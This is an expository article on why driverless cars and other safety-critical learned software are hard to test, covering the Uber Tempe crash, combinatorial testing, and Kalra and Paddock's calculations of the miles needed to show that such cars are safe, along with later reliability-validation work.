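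According to the guidebook, learning in the field is not yet widespread, but some systems are expected to receive updates from the developer weekly or even daily. These updates cause a similar problem. Testers of conventional software can sometimes show that a change to one part of a program cannot affect another part, and so keep their old results for that part. Retraining a network may change all its weights at once, so its testers cannot rule out effects in this way and must repeat at least some of the tests. By the time a month-long test campaign ends, the developer may already have replaced the version that was tested.

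### Factors missing from the list

All these counts start from a list of factors, and roads contain things that nobody has listed. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, expect learned systems to have to act in states they have never experienced. Practically every camera image is new in some trivial way, but novelty becomes dangerous when it affects the car's decision and the testers didn't think of it. For example, a car might follow a lorry carrying a load of traffic lights.

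Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that such surprises may have a heavy tail, in which a great many kinds, each very rare, together make up a large share of the total. If so, developers cannot make a car safe enough just by driving it, waiting for failures and fixing each one.

Suppose that a car meets a surprise it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles, and that its developers permanently fix each kind of surprise the first time they see it. If there are ten equally common kinds, each turns up once every 100,000 miles. A million miles of driving will almost certainly expose all ten, and once they are fixed the surprises stop. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, each turns up once in a billion miles. A million miles then exposes only about a hundred kinds, and fixing them lowers the rate of surprises by a tenth of one per cent.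 After a billion miles, 37 per cent of the kinds are still unseen, and the car still meets a surprise it cannot handle about every 27,000 miles.

Developers can get some idea of which world they are in. A rule from Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. The estimate is the share of past surprises whose kind has appeared exactly once. After a million miles in the first world, each kind has appeared about ten times, so the share is close to zero, while in the second world it is close to 100 per cent. Real driving presumably lies between the two. Someone also has to decide when two surprises are of the same kind, and a wrong decision can make the tail look much lighter or heavier than it is.

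Sparrow and colleagues give two reasons why testers cannot test even a representative sample of the combinations. The better reason is that testers probably don't know how often each combination occurs in use, so they cannot draw combinations at random in the right proportions. The other is that there are too many combinations, but a large number alone does not prevent sampling.

### The crash in Tempe

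On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct what the software did. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence to a tenth of a second.

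Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. Even within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the software could brake, the car could have stopped in just over 40 metres. But the software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "unknown object" and "vehicle" before classifying her as a bicycle.

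Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, so it never predicted that she would walk across the road. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. It then held off braking for one second because Uber had built in a delay to prevent violent reactions to false alarms.

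The situation was foreseeable, not a surprise from the heavy tail. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. The NTSB says that Uber should have anticipated the risk. Yet the software had no way to assign such a pedestrian the goal of crossing. It could predict a crossing only from her movement, and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

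Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so its roads had been covered many times over. A list of pedestrian behaviours would have been more useful, because it would have prompted someone to ask whether the car could handle a person pushing a bicycle. Tests on single images could also have missed the fault, because "bicycle" is a defensible label for one picture of a person pushing a bicycle. The danger came from what the software did when the label changed.

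According to the NTSB, the probable cause was instead that the operator, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at a phone. It listed Uber's poor management of safety among the contributing factors. The crash is therefore evidence that extensive driving can miss a known situation, but weaker evidence that more tests alone would have saved the woman. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That is good evidence that the engineers fixed this failure, but they already knew what to look for.

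### Coverage of code and coverage of situations

A common reply to the large numbers is that testers have never tried every input to anything, and that well-chosen tests can stand in for the rest. For conventional software, testers often choose tests by their effect on the code. *Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the main criterion for testing life-critical aviation software, modified condition/decision coverage. Take the rule "brake if an obstacle is ahead and getting closer, or if the passenger presses the stop button". Its three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations. The criterion requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own, and four well-chosen tests are enough.

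According to NIST, meeting this criterion typically takes 85 to 90 per cent or more of a software development budget, but it is little evidence that a neural network has been tested well. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the camera sees, so one picture of an empty car park can exercise practically every line of its code. Researchers have instead tried measuring the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate, known as neuron coverage. NIST considers it "far from clear" that this has much to do with safety. It still calls the testing and assurance of autonomous systems that include neural networks "an unsolved problem" on the page, which it updated in June 2026.

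Measures based on situations seem more promising. Neelofar and Aleti (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI*, measured the diversity and coverage of sets of simulated driving tests, and found a strong correlation with the number of bugs the tests exposed. A tester can use such a measure to choose between two sets of tests, or to see which areas the tests cover poorly, but cannot tell from the correlation how many bugs remain after the better set has run.

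### Equivalence classes

An equivalence class is a set of inputs that a system treats alike, so one test can stand for them all. Suppose a ticket machine charges a child's fare below the age of 16 and a pensioner's fare from 65. Instead of trying every age from 0 to 120, a tester can try 15, 16, 64 and 65, which cover all three classes and both boundaries, where programmers most often make mistakes. The tester can skip the other ages because the code uses the age only to compare it with 16 and 65. If the code were hidden, the tester couldn't rule out that the machine overcharges people aged exactly 37, since such a machine would pass all four tests.

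Testers of a learned system are like testers who cannot see the code. They sort inputs into classes based on human concepts such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian at dusk", but the network may group those inputs differently. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vision component that commands a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. The component would pass every test with a normal stop sign, so the tester's class would seem sound, but the car could still brake for a red poster or drive past a faded stop sign.

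Testers can partly check a class by changing something in a scene that should not matter, such as the colour of a pedestrian's jacket, and seeing whether the car responds differently. A single difference shows that the two scenes do not belong in the same class. Repeated agreement makes the class more believable, but only for the changes the testers thought of making.

### Testing combinations of factors

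Combinatorial testing, also called t-way testing, relies on a weaker assumption than that factors act separately. Testers still divide each factor into levels, but they choose tests so that every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. With t = 2 (pairwise testing), every level of rain must appear with every road layout, every layout with every speed, and so on.

Each test covers many combinations at once, so far fewer tests are needed than there are combinations. Twenty factors at five levels have 190 pairs of factors and 25 combinations for each pair, or 4,750 combinations. A standard construction covers them all in 50 tests. It starts with 25 tests, one for each choice of two numbers x and y from 0 to 4. Six columns contain the remainders of x, y, x + y, x + 2y, x + 3y and x + 4y after division by 5. The values in any two columns determine x and y, so every pair of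 values appears in those two columns exactly once.

Each of the twenty factors gets a different label made of two numbers from 1 to 6, such as (1, 4). In the first 25 tests, a factor takes its levels from the column given by the first number, and in another 25 it uses the column given by the second. Any two factors differ in at least one number, so at least one batch contains all 25 combinations of their levels. These fifty tests cover every pair of factors, while running the full list of combinations would have taken three million years. The same method works for up to 36 factors.

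Covering larger combinations takes more tests. Twenty factors at five levels have about 606 million six-way combinations. At least 15,625 tests are necessary, because any six factors alone have that many combinations. About 316,000 are always enough, because that many random tests would miss fewer than one six-way combination on average, so some list of that length must miss none. Those tests would take less than four days at one second each, or three years on a test track at five minutes each. Published arrays reduce the number of tests in a similar way on a smaller scale. One that NIST researchers use as an illustration covers every three-way combination of ten on-off factors in 13 tests, instead of the 1,024 needed to test every setting of all ten.

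The case for stopping at combinations of six factors rests on records of real faults. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* reports that in a series of studies from 1999 to 2004, most software failures depended on only one or two factors, and progressively fewer depended on three or more. In one web server, about 40 per cent of failures depended on a single value, and almost 90 per cent on three or fewer. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* adds that nobody has found a failure involving more than six factors since the first studies. If no failure ever needs more than six, testing every six-way combination of the right values is in a sense as good as testing everything. NIST cautions that this still does not guarantee finding every defect.

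The record may make faults look simpler than they are, because a fault that needs nine conditions at once seldom appears and is hard to diagnose when it does. But the record covers medical devices, browsers, servers and databases, and is far better evidence than exists for most testing methods.

### Whether the six-factor pattern holds for learned systems

NIST researchers have found a possible explanation for the pattern. They examined 7,685 branch conditions in avionics software and found that most involved few variables, with the number of variables per branch following roughly the same distribution as the number of factors per fault. Programmers rarely write a rule with seven conditions, so faults rarely need seven factors to trigger them. This explanation does not apply to a neural network, because nobody wrote its rules and each output may depend on thousands of inputs at once.

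The pattern fails at the level of pixels. Ellis and colleagues note that learned models are brittle to small perturbations of their input, including deliberate attacks. Some attacks change a network's output by shifting thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see, when shifting any six of those pixels by the same amounts would not. The pattern may still hold for larger features of a scene, such as weather, vehicles and road layout. NIST cites a fatal crash that it attributes to four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. But the number of factors depends on how the tester describes the scene. A tester who replaced the truck's colour and the sky's brightness with "contrast between obstacle and background" would have counted three. A tester who listed neither contrast nor truck colour could not have generated the case.

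Experiments on driving software give some support to combinatorial testing. In experiments that NIST lists, Klück and colleagues (2023) found that three-way testing exposed every type of fault on their list, while random testing and automated search for failures did not do so in every experiment. This is a good reason to use combinatorial testing to look for faults, but it does not establish that the faults of learned systems in general involve few factors, because the researchers could score only the types of fault they had listed.

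Fifty pairwise tests could have been enough to include the situation in the Tempe case, where a person wheeled a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The tests would have needed one factor for where a pedestrian crosses and another for what the pedestrian is pushing, and someone would have had to think of listing a bicycle under the second. Even then, the fault might not have appeared. A covering array may include a given combination only once, so it can easily miss a failure that happens once in a thousand times.

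## Kalra and Paddock's calculation of the miles needed

Road deaths are far rarer than one in a thousand tries. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock work out how far driverless cars would have to travel before we could tell from their record how often they kill people. They did this by calculation rather than experiment, putting accident statistics for human drivers into standard formulas from reliability testing and solving for the distance. Kalra disclosed having a spouse who was then a principal engineer on Google's driverless-car project, but anyone can check the results with a calculator.

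Kalra and Paddock's main statistics for human drivers come from 2013, when Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles. For every 100 million miles there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. To convert miles into years, they imagined a fleet of 100 driverless cars that drive 24 hours a day, every day of the year, at an average of 25 mph. This fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year.

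No fleet known to them was that large. Google had 55 cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015. They had been in 11 crashes, two of which injured someone and none of which killed anyone. Human drivers would cause an average of only 0.014 deaths over that distance, so a record without deaths was almost certain whether the cars were good or bad.

### Driving without a death

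The best-known answer, 275 million miles, is for the easiest case, in which the cars kill nobody during the test. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the chance of driving that mile without one. If each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ.

Suppose the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers, so that F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. With luck, they might still complete a long test without killing anyone. The testers therefore choose a distance at which such luck has a probability of only 5 per cent. For a confidence level C of 95 per cent, they solve Rⁿ = 1 − C, which gives

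n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R) = ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles.

The imagined fleet would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. Human drivers cause three deaths, on average, over the same distance. To rule out any low failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires a failure-free test long enough that about three failures would be expected at that rate. This is also why 300 successful crossings are enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred.

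The 95 per cent means that if the true death rate were above the limit, a run this long without a death would happen at most 5 per cent of the time (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 2019). The probability that the cars are safe is a different figure, because it also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. In two examples with different prior evidence, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a 95 per cent probability that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers requires 69 million and 476 million miles.

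The distance also depends on the confidence level. At 50 per cent, which car makers sometimes accept for components, it drops to 64 million miles, or about three years for the fleet, but cars as deadly as human drivers would pass the test half the time. At 99 per cent, the distance rises to about 420 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock present the 275 million miles as a lower bound because it applies only if the cars kill no one. Real cars will sometimes kill people, even if they are safer than human drivers. Cars that are 20 per cent safer would cause 2.4 deaths on average over that distance and have only a 9 per cent chance of causing none. That chance is 22 per cent for cars twice as safe as human drivers and 74 per cent for cars ten times as safe.

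### Measuring the death rate

Kalra and Paddock next ask how far the cars must drive to measure their death rate, allowing for deaths along the way. If the cars cause x deaths in n miles, the estimated rate is x/n. Random counts like this follow a Poisson distribution, in which a count that averages x typically varies by about √x. A 95 per cent interval therefore extends about 1.96√x either side of the count, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count.

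To know the death rate to within 20 per cent, the testers need 1.96/√x = 0.2, where x is the number of deaths, so x = (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to cause 96 deaths, which would take the imagined fleet 400 years. Precision of 5 per cent would take about 1,500 deaths and 141 billion miles, and no company could ethically set out to collect such evidence, however long it was willing to wait.

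Measuring the death rate of safer cars takes more miles, because testers still need to observe 96 deaths and the deaths are rarer. For cars with a tenth of the human death rate, the distance is 88 billion miles. But a regulator may only need to know that the rate is below the human one, which is easier to establish when the cars are much safer.

### Showing an improvement over human drivers

In their test of whether the cars are safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock limit the chance of passing cars that are no safer to 5 per cent. They aim for a statistical power of 80 per cent, meaning that cars that are safer would have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

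Let H be the human death rate and λ the cars' own rate. Over n miles, human drivers would cause Hn deaths and the cars λn, give or take √(λn). The testers declare the cars safer if the number of deaths they count, plus 1.645 times its square root, is still below Hn. (A bell curve has 5 per cent of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle.) If the average count only just meets this condition, bad luck will push the actual count over the limit half the time. To pass 80 per cent of the time, the cars need a further margin of 0.842√(λn). The gap between the two expected counts must therefore be

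Hn − λn = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(λn),

and solving for the distance gives

n = λ × (2.487/(H − λ))².

If the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, λ is 0.872 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years of driving for the fleet. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 124 people and the cars about 99. Without the margin for statistical power, n falls to 5 billion miles, or 225 years, but the test would then have only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

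The answer depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. Call the improvement A, so that λ = (1 − A)H. Substituting this into the formula gives

n = (6.185/H) × (1 − A)/A² ≈ 567 million miles × (1 − A)/A².

For small improvements, halving the improvement to be demonstrated roughly quadruples the distance needed. Demonstrating a 50 per cent improvement takes 1.1 billion miles. A 5 per cent improvement takes 215 billion miles, nearly 10,000 years of driving, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". Yet a 5 per cent improvement would save more than 1,600 lives a year at the 2013 level of American road deaths.

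Regulators could make the test easier by requiring only that the cars be at most slightly worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock mention this approach, called a non-inferiority test, but give no figures for it. If regulators accept a death rate up to 10 per cent above the human one, and the cars are in fact 20 per cent safer than human drivers, replacing H in Kalra and Paddock's formula with 1.1H gives about 5 billion miles. This is less than half the original distance, but it would still take the fleet 230 years.

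### Where the formula breaks down

For very large improvements, the formula gives answers that cannot be right. At A = 80 per cent, (1 − A)/A² is 0.2/0.64, or 0.3125, and the distance is 177 million miles. This is shorter than the 275 million miles needed when the cars kill nobody. Human drivers would cause 1.93 deaths on average in 177 million miles, with a 14.5 per cent chance of causing none. So even a perfect record over that distance could not support a claim at 95 per cent confidence.

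The problem comes from treating the number of deaths as if it followed a bell curve. Kalra and Paddock say this approximation can be used when the expected number of failures is above 30. In 177 million miles, cars 80 per cent safer than human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.4 deaths. With 80 per cent statistical power, the expected number falls below 30 for any improvement greater than about 31 per cent.

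An exact calculation uses the Poisson distribution itself. Testers first decide how many deaths, c, to allow, then find the distance over which cars as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of causing c deaths or fewer. Let m be the average number of deaths human drivers would cause over that distance. For c = 0, the condition is e⁻ᵐ = 0.05, so m = 3.00. For c = 1, it is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.05, so m = 4.74, and for c = 2, it is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05, so m = 6.30. *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for particle physicists, has a general formula for these limits.

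Dividing each m, the expected number of deaths, by the human drivers' rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile gives the distance in miles. Cars that are 80 per cent safer would cause a fifth as many deaths over that distance, so the same Poisson sums, with m/5 in place of m, give their chance of passing.

| Deaths allowed | Deaths expected from human drivers | Distance (miles) | Deaths expected from cars 80% safer | Chance that these cars pass |
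|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 0.60 | 55% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 0.95 | 75% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 1.26 | 87% |

The test's power first reaches 80 per cent when the testers allow two deaths, which requires about 580 million miles, more than three times the formula's figure. The fleet would need 26 years to drive that far instead of eight. Repeating the calculation for other improvements shows when the approximation is reliable.

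| Improvement over human drivers | Kalra and Paddock's formula (miles) | Exact Poisson test (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | 222 billion |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 12.9 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million |

The approximation is good enough for the figures people usually quote, and where it is badly wrong, it gives too few miles. Correcting it therefore strengthens Kalra and Paddock's case. They write that a fleet of 100 cars could not practically demonstrate any improvement of 5 to 90 per cent in the death rate. By their formula, demonstrating a 90 per cent improvement would take little more than three years of driving, which looks feasible. The exact answer is nearly 20 years, which fits their statement much better.

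### Injuries and crashes

All three distances are inversely proportional to the human rate, so they are shorter for more common events. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and reported crashes about 170 times. Kalra and Paddock give these results, with the years of driving for the imagined fleet in brackets.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
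|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A 20% improvement on the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

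The encouraging distances for injuries and crashes in the top row apply only if none happen. Google's cars had already been in 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, although seven were too minor to need reporting to the state. The bottom row is more realistic. Kalra and Paddock judge that the distances for injuries and crashes remain impractical unless the cars are at least 25 per cent better than human drivers.

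Within a week of the report's release, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, suggested judging driverless cars by crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and air bags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. Bishop estimated from the report's graph that a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

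Counting crashes instead of deaths is a sensible way to get evidence early, but it assumes that a crash involving a driverless car is no more likely to kill someone than a crash involving a human driver. American drivers cause about one death for every 174 reported crashes. Driverless cars might avoid most minor bumps in slow traffic but still occasionally fail to recognise a pedestrian at speed, and those crashes are more likely to be fatal. If driverless cars crashed half as often as human drivers but each crash was three times as likely to be fatal, they would kill 50 per cent more people per mile.

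In a reply with the same title, Thomas (2016) wrote that the cars would also have to drive in the same conditions as human drivers, in the same proportions. Kalra and Paddock added this requirement as a footnote when they published the work in a journal later that year. If 10 per cent of human miles are in snow, 10 per cent of the test miles must be too. A company that tests mainly on dry suburban streets can't count those miles towards a claim about all American driving.

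### Why the results are optimistic

Kalra and Paddock say they framed the comparison to give the fewest possible miles. They treat the human rate H as known, but give three reasons why it is not. First, a single year's figures are only an estimate of the true rate. Second, people under-report injuries by 25 per cent and crashes by 60 per cent, according to one study they cite, so they also plot higher human rates of 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. Third, human driving changes. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles.

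Random variation hardly matters for the yearly count of deaths, since a count of 32,719 typically varies by about 180, or half of one per cent. The death rate changes much more over time. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives the rate as 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014, 1.38 in 2021 and a projected 1.10 in 2025. Driverless cars with a rate of 1.20 would have been 13 per cent safer than the human drivers of 2021 and 9 per cent more dangerous than those of 2025. The human rate could easily change this much during a test lasting 12.5 years.

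Even the current rate is uncertain. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half*, published in November, puts it at 1.02. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, gives 1.12 for the same six months in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. The no-death distance would be 294 million miles on the first figure and 267 million on the second, a minor difference. But the two rates differ by nearly 10 per cent, so a developer claiming a 5 per cent improvement would first have to establish which human rate to use as the baseline.

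The number of miles needed also depends on which drivers and roads the human death rate covers. Kalra and Paddock use the rate for all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall one. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate and lengthen the test. The overall rate is also a suitable benchmark only for cars that can drive anywhere a person can. For a taxi service confined to the mapped streets of one city, the formulas still work, but the testers would need the human death rate on those streets.

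In the journal version, Kalra and Paddock add that developers will improve the cars during a test that lasts years, so even more miles may be needed. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the stricter view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. On this view, updating the imagined fleet every month would limit the evidence for each version to about 1.8 million miles, less than a hundredth of the distance needed to assess the death rate.

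The formulas assume that the failure rate stays constant and that each mile is independent of the rest. Zhao and colleagues are less strict about the first assumption. They accept that changing the learned parts of a car during testing would normally break it, but they think it might still roughly hold if simpler safety systems, which don't rely on machine learning, determine most of the car's reliability. Somebody would have to justify that for the particular car, since an update to the learned software can also change which mistakes the safety systems have to catch.

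### What the report does and does not conclude

Because test-driving alone is not enough, Kalra and Paddock recommend that developers and outside testers also use other methods, including simulation, accelerated testing, mathematical modelling, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies. They warn that even these may not establish safety before the public starts using the cars, so they also want regulation that adapts as evidence comes in.

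News coverage often dropped the word "alone". RAND's own news release was headlined *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), though RAND wrote in the text that other methods must supplement road tests. Fortune (2016) reported that self-driving cars cannot be tested for enough hours to determine their safety. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about deaths, but not to their conclusion about crashes. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) told Congress that there was "no proven, practical way" to determine safety before widespread use. Kalra was referring to the methods then available, and called some newer ideas promising.

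Papers also tend to cite the 275 million miles without the main condition, that nobody dies over that distance. *Certified Control* omits it when giving the figure as the distance for 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. *Are Automated Vehicles Safer than Manually Driven Cars?* (2019) credits Kalra and Paddock with an estimate that introducing the cars sooner could save more than half a million lives, but their report contains no such estimate. RAND's work on the consequences of waiting is a separate project by Kalra and David Groves, as RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* makes clear.

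Kalra and Paddock overstate their result when they write that test-driving cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths to any plausible standard, even if the cars perform perfectly. Their calculation gives the number of miles needed, but the time it takes to drive them depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in 46 days and 11 billion in a little over five years. Their conclusion does hold for the small test fleets of 2016, and it is hard to see how putting 10,000 unproven cars on public roads could count as testing before release.

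Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out the number of driving situations and the lack of a theory of software. They come closest to either subject in a footnote about air bags, where they explain that road testing is essential for driverless cars because the cars are very complex and the conditions they must handle are diverse and unpredictable. Typical car parts are much simpler, and engineers can define their operating conditions and recreate them in a laboratory. To test a curtain air bag, engineers measure how fast it inflates and how much gas it holds, at various temperatures and for various kinds of impact, and then crash whole cars.

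The footnote supports the claim that driverless cars meet too many situations to test, but gives no estimate of how many. Kalra and Paddock also don't explain why a few dozen laboratory tests should show how an air bag will behave in millions of untested crashes. Engineers rely on the physics of gas and fabric to extend the test results to those crashes.

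## What can be inferred from running without failure

By 1993, researchers in aviation software had reached much the same conclusion as Kalra and Paddock, for systems with even stricter requirements. The most quoted requirement for critical systems on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not extravagant. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

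In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test software to this kind of standard. They considered systems whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a flight of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours.

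| Copies running at once | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these waits are too short, because a single failure is a poor basis for estimating a rate. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford to run more than ten of them.

Much of the difficulty comes from how often these systems receive input. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has a very large number of chances to fail on each flight. If a system received only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the average wait would drop to 1.3 years. Emergency shutdown systems come closest to this because they act only when something else has gone wrong, whereas a driverless car makes decisions continuously.

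### Repairs and spare versions

Testers normally repair the faults they find, and reliability-growth models use the record of failures and repairs to predict how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. They assumed this trend would continue perfectly. At ten inputs a second, the program would then meet the 10⁻⁹ requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

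Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which most of these models do not account for.

Engineers can also run several separately written versions of a program and take the majority output, though Littlewood doubted that such versions fail independently. Suppose there are three versions, each wrong on one input in a million, and they handle one input a second. If they fail independently, the chance that two are wrong on the same input at least once in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

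Testing cannot settle whether versions of a program fail independently. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If joint failures actually happened once in 10⁷ hours, a thousand times as often, testers could run the system for 100 years and would probably still see none. In the best-known experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. The same objection applies to multiplying the failure rate of a car's cameras by that of its radar.

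### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after a long run without failure. They used Bayesian inference, in which the observer assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior), then revises those probabilities using the evidence (the posterior).

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If its failure rate is λ, the chance of such a run is e^(−λt₀). An observer who starts with no preference among the values of λ will then hold a posterior distribution of t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours at a given rate is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the posterior gives

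∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, a 9 per cent chance of running for another 10,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance of running for another million. It would have to run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of running for another billion.

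The formula is too pessimistic for cars. After 20 million miles without a death, it gives a fleet only a 50 per cent chance of driving another 20 million without one, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would do so 80 per cent of the time. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the starting assumption "rather unrealistic", because it gives absurdly high failure rates as much weight as low ones.

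In one example with a more realistic prior, an observer concludes after 1,000 failure-free hours that a program has an even chance of lasting a million. The observer must have put that chance at about 46 per cent before the test began, so the test added only about four percentage points.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid after 20 years. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but testers then had more reason to worry about whether the test equipment was trustworthy and could recognise a wrong answer. Littlewood and Strigini also objected that readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody could validate software. They think the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

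### Four assumptions behind a clean record

Any inference from a clean record, including Kalra and Paddock's, depends on four assumptions. The tests must include each kind of situation as often as it occurs in real use, a distribution called the operational profile. Each exposure must be independent of the others, the system must stay the same, and the testers must recognise every failure.

Tests that don't match the operational profile can greatly understate how dangerous a system is. Suppose a car kills people only in snow, which makes up 5 per cent of its miles in use but 0.1 per cent of its test miles. Its death rate in use will be 50 times its rate in the tests. A test of 275 million miles without a death would then show only that the cars are at most 50 times as deadly as human drivers. Testers who know both percentages can correct for the mismatch, but Sparrow and colleagues doubt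 that testers will know these figures, even when no adversary is involved.

This objection is weaker for a taxi company that tests on the streets it will serve, because ordinary driving there produces situations in roughly the right proportions without anyone having to list them. The objection is much stronger for staged tests, for a move to a new city and for military systems, since testers cannot sample the conditions of a future war. Even the taxi company's profile may shift if pedestrians learn that its cars always stop for them.

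It is doubtful that failures are independent, because every car in a fleet may run the same software. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly all at once. Suppose deaths come in groups of five, because one fault affects several cars on the same icy morning. Groups are then a fifth as common as deaths, so ruling out a given death rate takes five times as many miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles would rise to about 1.4 billion.

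Developers also keep updating the software, so the system rarely stays the same. A record of steady improvement does not solve this problem. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an update can make a car much worse, and that anyone extrapolating the earlier trend would not find out until the next failure.

Deaths have the advantage of being hard to miss, while counting more frequent events requires judgement. Companies testing on public roads often count disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the software. But drivers sometimes take over needlessly, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car notices a danger and they avoid harm only by luck. Zhao and colleagues add that drivers may become less alert as the software improves. Disengagements could therefore fall because the cars are safer or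 because the drivers are less attentive.

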